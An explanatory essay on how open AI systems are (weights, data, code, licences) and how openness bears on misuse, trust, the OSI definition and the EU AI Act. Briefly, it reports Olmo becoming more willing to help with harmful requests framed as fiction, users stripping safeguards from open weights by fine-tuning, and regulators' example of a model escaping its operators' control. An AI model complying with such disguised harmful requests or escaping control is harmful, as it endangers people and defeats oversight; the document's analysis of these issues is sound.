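# Degrees of openness in AI systems and their effects on misuse and trust

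## What can be open in an AI system, and what counts as misuse and trust?

An AI system is open to the extent that its developer lets other people see, use and change it. Some developers publish nearly everything they made while building the system. Others publish the finished model and little else, or keep the model on their own computers and let customers send it questions. The choice affects who can watch how people use the system, who can check the company that runs it, and whether anyone outside the company has good reason to trust the system.

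### The parts of an AI system

Building a chatbot takes several steps, and each produces something the developer could publish. The developer chooses an architecture, which is the mathematical design of the model, and gathers a large body of text. Training code runs the text through the model and adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts the text well. Further training on examples of good and bad answers turns the model into an assistant. The developer then tests the assistant, adds filters and account rules, writes a system prompt and opens the service. Once the service is open, its servers can record every exchange.

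| Component | What it is | What it lets an outsider do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers the model learned in training | Run the model, test it without asking anyone, and train it further |
| Architecture | The design of the model: its layers and how they connect | Write software that runs the weights, and compare designs |
| Training code | The programs and settings that turned data into weights | Check the developer's method, or repeat it given the data and enough computers |
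| Training data | The text, images and rated answers the model learned from | Search for private, copyrighted or dangerous material, and trace a behaviour to its source |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that go in front of every user's conversation | Read what the operator told the model to favour, avoid or conceal |
| Evaluation results | Scores on tests of ability and safety | Compare the developer's claims with independent measurements |
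| Safeguards | Training, filters and account rules against harmful use | Test whether the protections work, or look for a way round them |
| Usage records | Logs of what people asked and what the system answered | Look for harmful use, and see how the system behaves in service |

The weights matter most for control. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that anyone who has them can change the model's behaviour at little cost by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on new examples. But weights are almost impossible to read, because they are a very long list of numbers rather than source code that a programmer can follow line by line. Paris and Rismani (2025), in *When Openness Fails*, give this as one reason why the principles of open-source software need adapting for AI.

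Training data can supply some of the missing explanation. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit, announced a family of language models in *Olmo 3* in November 2025 and published the training data and code along with the weights. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, later used this material to investigate a fault. A late stage of training, in which the model learned from pairs of answers labelled better and worse, had made Olmo more capable in general but also more willing to help with harmful requests, such as a request for dangerous instructions placed inside a made-up story. Ai2 reported in September 2026 that Goodfire had traced part of the change to pairs in which the "better" answer encouraged the model to go along with a harmful request. The researchers could then alter the data and measure the effect. Ai2 has an interest in advertising its own openness,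 but the value of the data does not depend on Ai2's account, because with the weights alone Goodfire could have measured the fault but would have had to guess at the cause.

Written descriptions are a weaker substitute. Model cards and datasheets are the standard summaries of a model and its data. Paris, Moon and Guo (2025) note in *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* that these summaries make inspection easier but don't always make it possible to audit or rebuild the model. Rebuilding also takes computers and money.

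### Disclosure, access and permission

People use the word "open" to describe disclosure (what outsiders know about a system), access (what they can use or run), and permission (what the licence allows). A developer can grant one and withhold the others. Meta released its most advanced models of 2025 with downloadable weights, so anyone could run them, but Özcan and colleagues observe that it published no assessment of them against its own safety framework. A company could also publish its system prompt and test results while keeping the model on its own servers.

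Providers can even give customers quite deep access to a model without any disclosure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by an international group of experts, lists OpenAI's GPT-5 as a model that customers can fine-tune through an API, which lets outside software send requests to a model on the provider's computers. These customers can adjust the model's behaviour without seeing its weights.

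Anyone can download Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, but some companies need Moonshot's permission to sell the use of it to others. *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), an article from the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, reports that a company selling the use of K3 needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any twelve months. Purely internal use is exempt. The threshold counts all revenue, so a giant cloud provider needs an agreement as soon as it offers K3, while a start-up that earns $19 million solely from hosting models does not.

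Licences are also hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's terms expressly forbade. The risk of misuse therefore depends more on what people are able to do with a model than on what its licence permits.

What they can do depends in turn on their money, equipment and skill. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) call this accessibility and distinguish it from availability, which is whether the developer has released the component. They estimated that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights are free to download, took at least $200,000 worth of specialised chips, not counting servers. People can use a closed chatbot with just a phone.

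Openness also depends on who receives a component. A developer may publish it to the world, show it to vetted people who accept conditions, or give it to a regulator in confidence. The law sometimes decides this. The EU AI Act requires a summary of a model's training data, and KIberblick's *Prelude 9B* (2026), a report in the German trade press, notes that a European consortium attached one to the public page of its new model. The right audience varies with the component. Publishing usage records would expose the private conversations of everyone who used the service, so it seems sensible to share them only with vetted researchers or a regulator. Publishing a system prompt doesn't carry this risk because it contains no customer's secrets.

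Recipients also differ in how much they can use a release. Paris and Rismani imagine an organisation that publishes the weights, code and data of a language model for a minority dialect under a permissive licence. If the dialect's speakers do not know that they can download and change the model, the release gives them very little.

### Full disclosure, partial disclosure and closed models

Full disclosure means publishing the weights, code, documentation and either the training data or enough detail for others to rebuild it. Ai2's Olmo 3 is a sound example as of late 2026, and Goodfire's investigation is good evidence that outsiders can obtain and work with its training data. Ai2 has continued the practice, and on 30 November 2026 it began another series of open releases with Olmicro, a set of five small models for studying how abilities develop during training.

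Some recent models were advertised as fully open before all their training data was available. The Institute of Foundation Models, part of a university in Abu Dhabi, described its K2 Horizon models as "fully open" on 3 September 2026. A day later, according to KIberblick's *K2 Horizon* (2026), the public could not download the training data linked from the models' own pages. By mid-November, Xing's *K2-Horizon* (2026) listed the pre-training data among the released materials. Prelude 9B, the European model, came out on 3 December under the heading "Fully open, end to end", but a footnote to OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B* lists the data for the final phase of training as "coming soon". Neither case looks like bad faith, but a buyer who chose K2 Horizon in September for its reproducibility would have had the weights and only a promise of the training data.

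Partial disclosure covers a wide range of releases in which the developer publishes some components or facts and withholds others, or gives access only to some people. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes such releases as attempts to balance the benefits of openness against risk and commercial secrecy. Moonshot, for example, released Kimi K3's weights, a technical report on its methods and three pieces of the software used to train it, but its announcement, published on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 as *Kimi K3开放日*, does not list training data. The announcement gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly seven times that of Llama 3.1 405B, so few people will be able to run it at home. NVIDIA discloses more about its Nemotron models, releasing much of the data but not all of it, according to Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026).

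Outsiders can use a closed model only through the developer's own service, or not at all. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, introduced in September 2026, runs only at OpenAI, as KIberblick reported at the time. In a late October lecture, Lambert still listed the GPT and Claude families among the models available only through an API. However, the label applies to individual models rather than whole companies. OpenAI has also published weights as GPT-OSS, which *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) classes as partially open.

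### Misuse by users and misuse by operators

User misuse is harmful use of a system by people with access to it. A fraudster might have a model write convincing fake invoices, or a hacker might use one to find a way into a hospital's computers. Operator misuse is harmful or deceptive use of a system by the company that builds or runs it. An operator might secretly switch to a cheaper model, advertise safety tests it never ran, or instruct a shopping assistant to steer customers towards the operator's own goods.

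Openness affects the detection of these differently because the evidence is in different places. Evidence of user misuse is in the exchanges between the user and the model. If the model is closed, those exchanges pass through the operator's computers, where the operator can search them, refuse requests and shut down accounts. Once the developer publishes the weights, a user can run the model on private hardware, where nobody else sees the exchanges. Solaiman and colleagues describe locally run models as hard or impossible to monitor. The user can also remove the safeguards by fine-tuning, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

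Evidence of operator misuse lies in the system prompt, the filters, the training data and the internal test results, which the operator holds and may prefer to keep private. Solaiman and colleagues observe that an interface can hide layers between the user and the model, such as content filters, and so mislead the user about how the model itself performs. If the weights are published, an outsider can run the model without those layers and compare the answers, but the developer can no longer observe people who run the model themselves.

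An operator that can see every query may still miss a harmful one. Solaiman (2025), in *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, notes that the attacker who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck on 1 January 2025 had used ChatGPT to help plan the attack, and that oversight becomes difficult when a service receives millions of queries a day. Even when a model's weights are published, they do not reveal the instructions a company gives its own copy of the model.

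The trade-off between allowing outside scrutiny and being able to monitor users arises mainly when a company releases its model's weights. A company can publish its system prompt or safety evaluations for others to scrutinize and still log what users do. Publishing the details of safeguards is riskier, because the details that help an auditor test a filter may also help an attacker get past it.

### Trust and trustworthiness

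Trust is an attitude. A person who trusts a system or a company relies on it without checking every step, and accepts some risk in doing so. Trustworthiness is a property of the system or company, the extent to which it does what people rely on it to do. Either can change without the other. For example, trust in a poor model may rise because its interface is friendly, or trust in a good one may fall after a scandal at the company.

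Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system or company is. Suppose a model answers 70 out of 100 legal questions correctly. A user who expects 95 correct answers will skip checks that would have caught mistakes, and a user who expects 40 will turn down useful help. Users also have to calibrate their trust separately for each task, since a model that translates well may be unreliable on questions about medicines.

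Disclosure should lower trust in an AI system when there is a fault to find. Goodfire's findings, for example, gave readers reason to trust Olmo less with harmful requests framed as fiction. Greater trust is therefore not quite the right aim, although Ai2 writes that it exposes its whole development process to "engender greater trust".

Companies' statements raise the same problem. In October 2026 Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, a successor to K3, and said it had removed material on cyberattacks from the training to limit misuse of the open release. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that in Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, the model meant for release solved 81% of the tasks, a version trained with that material included solved 90.5%, and the older K3 had solved 33.3%. The cuts removed only a small part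 of the new model's gain over K3. An outsider with the weights can test how well the released model hacks, but would also need the comparison version or the training data to confirm that the cuts made the difference. Without either, the outsider has to rely on Moonshot's statement.

### Binary or graded

Those who treat openness as binary hold that a system either meets a fixed standard, such as the Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition, or is not open. This gives the word a definite meaning, and a partial release does not qualify. But it also groups very different systems together. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the data recipe the definition requires, so by this test all sixteen count as not open, just like GPT-6 Astra.

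Those who treat openness as a matter of degree want to record such differences. In the interview study *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), participants described a range from merely being able to use a system to seeing completely how developers built it. Özcan and colleagues propose that developers open each model only as far as the evidence of its safety allows. But a scale also lets a developer that publishes very little call itself partly open. This encourages open-washing, the practice of calling a system open while withholding what people would expect an open system to include. One step on the scale is also irreversible, because developers cannot take back weights they have released.

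## Why do some hold that openness is all or nothing?

The idea that a thing is either open or not comes from software licensing. Since the late 1990s the Open Source Initiative, an American nonprofit, has kept the Open Source Definition, a list of conditions for software licences. A program is open source if and only if its licence meets every condition. Anyone who receives an open source program may use it for any purpose, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes, all without asking the owner. A programmer who wants to build on somebody else's code can quickly check whether its licence qualifies.

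AI developers began to use the term "open source" for models that came with very different contents and conditions, so the Open Source Initiative wrote a second standard, the Open Source AI Definition. More than 100 people from 27 countries took part, according to the Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025). The board approved version 1.0 in October 2024, and the Initiative had not replaced it by November 2026.

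### What the definition requires

The Open Source Initiative applied the four freedoms to AI unchanged, but it was harder to decide what developers must release so that people can exercise them. Permission to modify a program is of little use to someone who has only the compiled machine instructions, so open-source programmers also supply the source code. An AI system has no single file equivalent to source code. The Initiative's definition of open-source AI therefore requires the weights, the complete code used to train and run the system, and "data information", enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The same conditions apply to models and weights released separately, so weights alone never qualify.

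The developer must describe all the data the model learned from, including data it cannot share, but does not have to publish it. The description must cover where the data came from and how people selected, labelled and filtered it. The developer must also list the data available publicly or from third parties and say where to get it, even if a third party charges a fee. A hospital could publish a model trained on patients' scans, describe the scans in detail, keep them private, and still call the model open source.

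In its 2025 report, the Initiative stated the condition more strictly, requiring the complete data or, where distribution is impossible, information detailed enough to reproduce it. But the definition itself does not require developers to publish data they hold and could lawfully share.

### The argument against degrees

Some people in the debate over training data proposed a way out: admit that openness is a spectrum, and let each system take its place on it. The Initiative's staff rejected this in a forum post, *An explanation of why there is no "degree of open"*. They compared the user of restricted software to a prisoner. A prisoner who can walk in the yard for an hour a day is better off than one chained to a wall, but neither is free, and the difference between them is one of "degrees of deprivation". Freedom begins at the prison gate. In steps, the argument runs as follows:

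1. A system is open source if its users have the four freedoms.
2. A user either has a freedom or lacks it. A licence that forbids commercial use does not grant part of the freedom to use the system for any purpose. It withholds that freedom.
3. Systems that withhold a freedom differ only in how much they withhold.
4. Systems that grant all four freedoms differ only in other respects, such as how their makers run the project.
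5. So no system is more open source than another.

The post illustrates the fourth step with two well-known programs that are equally open source but run differently. SQLite, a small database, has few contributors and no public development plan, while Kubernetes, which manages large groups of servers, has an elaborate community with strict rules.

OpenForum Europe, an organisation that promotes open technology, took the same position when it welcomed the AI definition: "Open Source is not a gradient, it is a binary." It argued that people have always answered yes or no when asked whether they have the four freedoms, and that talk of gradients would blur the question. It acknowledged that the line may occasionally need clarifying in new contexts.

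Another argument is practical. One supporter, replying to the forum post, recalled the quarrels of the 1990s over which free licences were the right ones. The Open Source Definition treated every licence that met it as equally free, and the supporter thought nobody would have paid attention to a licence described as "80% free". The supporter seems right about how the term succeeded, because people who disagree about much else can share a standard if they have to agree on only one thing.

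The argument for two categories works well for permissions. A licence either lets a shop use a model commercially or does not, and a court could decide which. The argument works less well for study, because how well people can study a system depends on how much of it they have. The definition's own wording reflects this, since a developer has to judge what counts as "sufficiently" detailed information and a "substantially" equivalent system. A cut-off of this kind is reasonable, and many countries treat people as adults at eighteen although they mature gradually. But systems on the same side of the cut-off can differ in how well people can study them.

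The fourth step has a similar weakness. Two models can both meet the definition even if one comes with its training data and the other with only a description of it. Goodfire traced Olmo's fault to particular pairs of answers in the data. With only a description, it would have had to write its own pairs and hope they were similar. Unlike the difference between SQLite and Kubernetes, this one affects how far people can exercise the freedom to study. The Initiative would have no reason to require code or data information, or even the source code of ordinary programs, if freedom meant only permission, regardless of what people could do with it, as a defender could argue.

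The prison analogy has the same limits. A person on parole has left prison but has to report to an officer and may not be able to travel. A prisoner would also care a good deal about whether they were chained up or allowed into the yard.

So the argument shows that "open source" can have a fixed definition that a system either meets or doesn't, but openness itself may still be a matter of degree.

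The Initiative's more recent writing fits this narrower conclusion. *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better*, a post from September 2026, ranks open-source models highest, followed by open-weight models and then closed models. It says that open weights let people exercise some of the freedoms, and "only to a certain degree". The ranking is compatible with the prison analogy, which already allows for degrees of deprivation. The quoted phrase is harder to reconcile with the second step, because people do not simply have or lack a freedom that they can exercise to a degree.

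Three ranks are also too few to describe the releases of 2026. The post says that open-weight models share no other components, but Kimi K3 came with some of its training software and Nemotron with much of its data. To show what open source makes possible, the post describes an experiment on Olmo in which researchers added new information to the training data and watched the model memorise or forget it. They used the full dataset and copies of the model saved during training, but a developer could meet the definition of open source without publishing its dataset.

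The Open Source Initiative's definition makes little difference to detecting user misuse. Olmo meets it and K3 doesn't because of its licence, but people can run either model unobserved. The definition matters more for operator misuse and trust, because it requires developers to release code and information about their data that outsiders can check.

### Critics who want a higher bar, and critics who want degrees

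Many free-software advocates agree that there should be a single threshold for openness but think the Initiative set it too low. Writing for the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software, Kühn (2024) says in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"* that the public cannot reproduce a system if its developer withholds the training data. Kühn says the Initiative refused to require the data because no existing system could have met that requirement, and that this refusal gave more influence to companies that stood to gain from having their systems declared open source.

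Kühn also objected to the timing. The original Open Source Definition came at least twelve years after industry had widely adopted free programs, but the Initiative had only a handful of large language models to study in 2024. Kühn wanted it to publish "recommendations" instead, and warned that once companies rely on version 1.0, the Initiative will find it nearly impossible to tell them that their systems no longer qualify. Kühn doesn't claim to know where the line belongs and expects the answer to take at least a decade. If so, a binary test offers less certainty for now than its supporters suggest, because they may have to move the line.

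A year later, FOSS Force's *Avoid OSAID* (2025) reported that Bruce Perens, who drafted the original Open Source Definition, and Amanda Brock were still unconvinced. Critics had complained that OSAID lacked a data requirement, but also that the term "open source" should not apply to AI at all, and that stretching it would make it useless.

In one of its two replies on training data, given in its answers to questions about *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, the Initiative argues that the data is not the equivalent of source code, because practitioners do not necessarily use it to modify a trained model. This is true of fine-tuning, which starts from the weights. But the Initiative also acknowledges there that training data is important for studying a model, so its reply answers the objection only for the freedom to modify a model, not for the freedom to study it.

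The second reply is that developers may have no legal right to publish their training data. The Open Source Initiative's 2025 report pointed out that patients may agree to let developers train a medical model on their records without agreeing to publication. EU copyright law lets developers train on some protected works but not distribute copies of them. Copyright also differs between countries, so a dataset that is lawful in one may be unlawful in another. Italy, for example, claims rights over images of Michelangelo's *David*. These are good reasons to exempt particular data, but weaker reasons for a rule that never expressly requires publication, even of data with no such problem.

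Another forum contributor, in *Squaring the Circle of Open Source AI without Data*, suggested a compromise that would require developers to use data the public can obtain, even if it has no open licence. The contributor's example was Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages that Amazon's cloud service hosts free of charge. The rule would let outsiders inspect the data and would avoid most arguments about licences, but it would exclude the hospital's model even if the hospital described its scans carefully.

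Some academics object to drawing a single line at all. One who had contributed to the Initiative's drafting process wrote in the thread *What do you think of the Open Source AI Definition?* that researchers readily accept that openness comes in degrees and has several components. This contributor argued that researchers can work perfectly well under a licence that forbids certain uses, but that missing data is a serious obstacle. The definition reverses these priorities. Under it, a model released with all its data fails if its licence forbids a few harmful uses, while a model with a permissive licence and a good description of its data passes. The forum post on degrees partly answers this objection by saying that users are free to value other qualities in a project, but the label still doesn't help researchers find the models that are most useful to study.

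The Initiative describes version 1.0 as a starting point. In October 2026 it held the first of its *Open Source AI Salons* (2026), a series of meetings on the definition's future.

### A yes-or-no test in European law

The EU AI Act attaches legal consequences to being open source. It has separate rules for AI systems, such as a finished chatbot or a program that sorts job applications, and for general-purpose models, which developers can build into many systems.

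Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences from the Act, but with large exceptions. The Act still covers high-risk systems, such as hiring software, and systems that engage in prohibited practices. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists nine such practices. The ban on the ninth, generating sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material, takes effect in December 2026. The Act also covers systems with transparency duties under Article 50, such as chatbots that must tell people they are talking to a machine and generators that must mark their output as artificial. An open-source spam filter is exempt, but the Act imposes very few requirements on a proprietary one either.

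For models, the exemption in Article 53(2) has more effect. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a free and open-source licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute it, and must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The developer then does not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators, including an account of how it trained and tested the model, or documentation for companies that build the model into their products. Under Article 54(6), a developer from outside the EU also does not have to appoint a representative there. Every developer must still adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, publish a summary of the training content and cooperate with regulators.

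The legislators explained the remaining duties in *Recital 104*, part of the Act's introductory text. Like the Initiative's critics, they reasoned that an open licence does not necessarily reveal much about the training data or whether the developer respected copyright. Recitals help readers interpret the Act but, as Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) notes, are not legally binding.

The Commission set out the details in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). A licence fails if it permits only research, requires a separate commercial agreement for some uses, or limits the number of users. Kimi K3's licence would fail under these rules because of its revenue threshold. A developer may sell support but may not require people to buy it in order to use the model. The Commission also accepts identity checks on people who download a model, and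 narrow bans on uses that would seriously endanger public safety. The Initiative's definition requires freedom of use for any purpose, so a licence with such a ban could meet the Commission's criteria but fail the Initiative's.

| | Open Source AI Definition 1.0 | Exemption for models in the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Required | Required |
| Training code | Required | Not required |
| Training data | Detailed information required | Not a condition, but all developers must publish a summary |
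| Licence that makes large companies seek a separate agreement | Fails | Fails, on the Commission's reading |
| Licence with a narrow ban on dangerous uses | Fails | Can pass, on the Commission's reading |
| Model with systemic risk | No special rule | No exemption |

The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the dangers of the most capable models. The European Commission's examples are a model that makes chemical or biological weapons easier to develop and one that escapes its operators' control. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. A developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can classify models below the threshold the same way.

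Developers of these models must test them against attack, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, whatever the licence. According to the recital, transparency and an open licence are not enough to excuse them. The exclusion fits the exemption's purpose, because publishing a model's weights can replace some of the paperwork about the model but doesn't stop a user from asking it for help with a weapon.

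These provisions were in force in December 2026. The EU had amended the Act in July through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks every change and shows none to the open-source clauses in Articles 2, 53 and 54.

Since 2 August the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

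### What a sharp line gains and what it invites

A company planning a release needs to know in advance which duties it will have, and it could not learn this from a scale of openness unless the law also set thresholds on that scale. Jordan Maris, the Initiative's policy analyst, argued at its 2025 presentations that without a clear definition, "open source" becomes a marketing term while governments are writing special rules for it.

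A single standard also makes a false claim easier to expose. Outsiders could disprove the claim that K2 Horizon was "fully open" just by trying the links to its training data. If the developers had called it "largely open", outsiders would have had little to disprove.

Some conditions for calling a system open are much easier to check than others. Anyone can read a licence or download a file. Checking whether a description of the training data is good enough might require building a substantially equivalent system, which would be very expensive for a large model. An outsider with only the description also cannot tell whether the developer has left out an embarrassing source. In such cases the label depends partly on trust in the developer, even though it was supposed to reduce the need for that trust.

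A sharp line also encourages developers to do only what the test literally requires. *Open Source and AI*, by the French consultancy inno³, calls the EU's version minimalist because it guarantees neither access to training data nor a practical chance of rebuilding the model, and warns that it invites open-washing. Under Article 53(2), a developer that publishes its weights with the required information can skip the technical documentation, and it gains nothing further by disclosing more. The regulator can still ask questions, but the developer has no standing duty to document its tests.

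Developers just short of the line also have an odd incentive. If a revenue clause in the licence is the only obstacle, a developer gains the exemption by deleting the clause, but not by keeping it and publishing all the model's training data. Cloud companies would prefer the deletion, but a researcher trying to find out why the model helps with harmful requests would learn more from the data.

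## How is openness measured by degrees, and how do current models score?

A scale of openness can give a developer credit for publishing its training data even when a licence clause keeps the model outside a legal exemption. Some researchers place each release on a single line from closed to open. Others score the parts of a system separately to produce a profile, such as "weights public, code partly public, data secret". Combining those scores into one number requires deciding how much each part should count.

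### A single line from closed to open

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorted AI systems from 2018 to 2022 into six levels by how much access outsiders got when the developer first announced each system.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | At most an announcement and some chosen samples | Google's image generator Imagen |
| Gradual or staged | More of the system in steps | OpenAI's GPT-2, released in four sizes over nine months |
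| Hosted | A web page or app where they can type requests | The image generator Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | A connection for their own software, sometimes with fine-tuning | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Every component, with no restriction on who may have it | BLOOM, built by the BigScience research community |

More open systems are easier for outsiders to audit, but misuse is harder for developers to control. The step from API access to downloads matters most for user misuse, because developers can no longer log requests or limit their number once users can download a model. Developers can restrict downloads to approved people, though Solaiman warns that those people may share the files.

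Staged release is hard to place on the scale because it describes a schedule rather than an amount of access. GPT-2 was a staged release in 2019 and is now classed as downloadable. The levels also measure access rather than disclosure, so two companies that offer only an API share a level even if only one describes its training data.

In Solaiman's data, language models with fewer than six billion parameters tended to be open, while large companies kept their more powerful models closed. That pattern no longer holds. Kimi K3 is far larger, and its weights are public. *AI Openness* (2026), a report from OpenUK, a British organisation that promotes open technology, describes it as a challenger to the best models.

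Economists need a finer scale than six levels to calculate how a developer would respond to a rule. In *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) therefore represent openness as a number from 0 to 1. At 0 the developer does not release the model, and at 1 it publishes every component without restrictions on use. A regulator announces a threshold, θ, and a penalty, p, for models that fall below it. The developer then chooses how open to make a model of performance α₀, and another company fine-tunes it for a special purpose, raising its performance to α₁. The two companies bargain over the revenue, which the researchers set equal to α₁.

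Opening the model has costs and benefits for the developer. For each unit of openness it spends α₀ on documentation and safety work, and gives up the share δ of the revenue that it could have charged for a closed model. In return it gains εα₁ in reputation and saves cα₁ in running costs, because users of open models pay for their own computers. Meeting the threshold is worthwhile only if the penalty is at least

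p = θ × [α₀ + (δ − ε − c) × α₁].

Suppose α₀ and α₁ are both 1, the developer would keep all the revenue from a closed model (δ = 1), ε is 0.15 and c is 0.01. The penalty must then be at least 1.84θ, where θ is the threshold, to make the developer open the model. That is about 0.37 for a threshold of 0.2 and 0.74 for a threshold of 0.4. If the penalty is any smaller, the developer pays it and keeps the model closed. If the threshold and the penalty are both very high, the developer withdraws from the market.

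The effect of a rule also depends on how good the model is initially. When a model performs poorly, a well-chosen rule can benefit both the developer and the company that fine-tunes the model, because the second company can improve a partly open model and there is more revenue to share. When a model is already strong, a rule can at most move money from the developer to the fine-tuning company.

These results leave out safety risks, and Qiu and colleagues call their single scale a "modeling abstraction". The scale doesn't show which components a developer has released, which would matter to a regulator. A real developer required to reach 0.4 would publish whatever was cheapest, and its score would be the same whether that was documentation or the training data.

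### Scoring the parts separately

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024), in *Rethinking open source generative AI*, argue that openness is both composite, meaning that it has several elements, and gradient, meaning that each element comes in degrees. The two researchers, who work at Radboud University in the Netherlands, score a text model on 14 features:

- Five concern availability: the code, the data and weights of the base model, and the data and weights from the further training that turns it into an assistant.
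- Six concern documentation: the code's documentation, a description of the architecture, a preprint, a peer-reviewed paper, a model card and a datasheet.
- Three concern access: an installable software package, an API and the licence.

An open feature earns 1 point, a partly open one 0.5 and a closed one 0, and every feature counts equally. BloomZ, an assistant from the BigScience community, and Meta's Llama 2 illustrate the method. BloomZ came with code for training and running it, a detailed account of its data and several peer-reviewed papers. Meta gave the weights of Llama 2 to people who filled in a form, and shared scripts for running the model but no training code. It described the training data as "a new mix of data from publicly available sources".

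The Model Openness Framework, which White and colleagues published in the same year, covers many of the same components but sorts models into three classes instead of adding up points. The lowest class, Open Model, requires the weights, architecture and basic documentation under open licences. The middle class, Open Tooling, adds the code for training, running and testing the model. The highest, Open Science, adds the training data and a full research paper. Each class also requires everything in the one below. Using classes avoids arguments about how many points a dataset is worth, but it fixes the order in which components count, so a developer that publishes all its training data but withholds its training code stays in the lowest class.

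Other scholars doubt that a ranking is useful. In *Unbundling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma propose a matrix with rows for data, weights, source code, documentation and operating records, computing infrastructure, and safety mechanisms. Each can be open, partly open or closed. They do not combine the rows into one score, because opening the same component can serve one public goal and damage another. If a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, open operating records help investigators find out whether a sensor failed or the software misidentified the pedestrian. But criminals could use open records from a bank's fraud detector to learn which transactions it flags. They want policymakers to decide component by component, and suggest that academics could have broad access to a system while only regulators see its sensitive operating records.

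They also name five typical arrangements. These are "fully open"; "partially open", where the developer publishes some components; "transparent but restricted", where it explains its methods publicly but withholds the weights and data; "opaque with controlled access", where a few partners can work with components under confidentiality agreements; and "fully closed". Whether a transparent but restricted system is more open than an opaque one with controlled access depends on whether the question is about the public or the partners, because the public learns more from the first, but the partners can do more with the second.

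The matrix describes a system well, but a buyer can't use it alone to choose between two systems. Ranking them still requires adding up scores.

### How the weighting decides the order

Two hypothetical systems can each be scored from 0 to 1 on weights, documentation, data and code. The developer of system A publishes the model's weights and half of the desired documentation. The developer of system B withholds the weights but documents everything and publishes half of its data and half of its code. The importance of each component is called its share of the total, to avoid confusion with the model's weights.

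| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 | 0 |
| Data | 0 | 0.5 |
| Code | 0 | 0.5 |
| Documentation | 0.5 | 1 |
| Total with equal shares (a quarter each) | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| Total if weights count for half and the rest a sixth each | 0.58 | 0.33 |

Model B scores as more open than model A when every component counts equally, but A scores higher once the model weights count for more than a third of the total and the other components split the rest equally. A hospital that needs to run a model on its own computers has good reason to give the weights more than a third, while a regulator looking for private information in the training data has good reason to give them less. A single score therefore depends on a judgement about what openness is for, and a reader who sees only the total cannot tell what that judgement was.

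Giving every feature equal weight is also a judgement. In Liesenfeld and Dingemanse's scheme, six of the 14 features concern documentation, so documentation makes up 43% of the total, while the two sets of model weights make up 14%. A peer-reviewed paper counts as much as all the base model's training data. If they had divided the data into web pages, books and code, it would have counted for more without anybody deciding that it should. They acknowledge that other choices are possible, and that someone who needs to know what a model learned from could give the data a larger share.

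Schemes that rank models on a single scale strongly favour releasing the weights. On Solaiman's scale, A counts as downloadable and so ranks above B, however much B's developer publishes about the data. B could not qualify for even the lowest class of the Model Openness Framework.

If one system is at least as open as another in every component, and more open in at least one, it scores higher however the components are weighted, as long as each counts for something. BloomZ and Llama 2 were close to this case, since BloomZ matched or beat Llama 2 on every point that Liesenfeld and Dingemanse discuss. A profile shows such cases, and also shows when two developers have made different trade-offs.

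Models with equal openness scores can also have opposite effects on misuse. If every component counts equally, a developer that publishes only the weights and one that publishes only complete documentation both score 0.25, but only the second can still monitor its users. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, partly avoids this problem in its Openness Index by plotting a model's availability against its transparency.

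### How open models scored from 2024 to 2026

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse's 2024 survey covered 40 text generators and six image generators that their makers called open, and included ChatGPT and DALL-E as closed comparisons. BloomZ, Ai2's OLMo Instruct and LLM360's AmberChat came close to full openness. Models whose makers had published little besides the weights ranked in roughly the bottom third, and some scored barely higher than ChatGPT. The models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere all ranked low. Among the image generators, only Stable Diffusion had been open to outside scrutiny, and auditors found legal problems and disturbing content in its training data.

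The survey is good evidence of what developers meant by "open" in 2024, because each judgement links to public evidence that readers can check. It covers only systems whose makers claimed some openness, apart from those included for comparison, so it isn't evidence about the industry as a whole.

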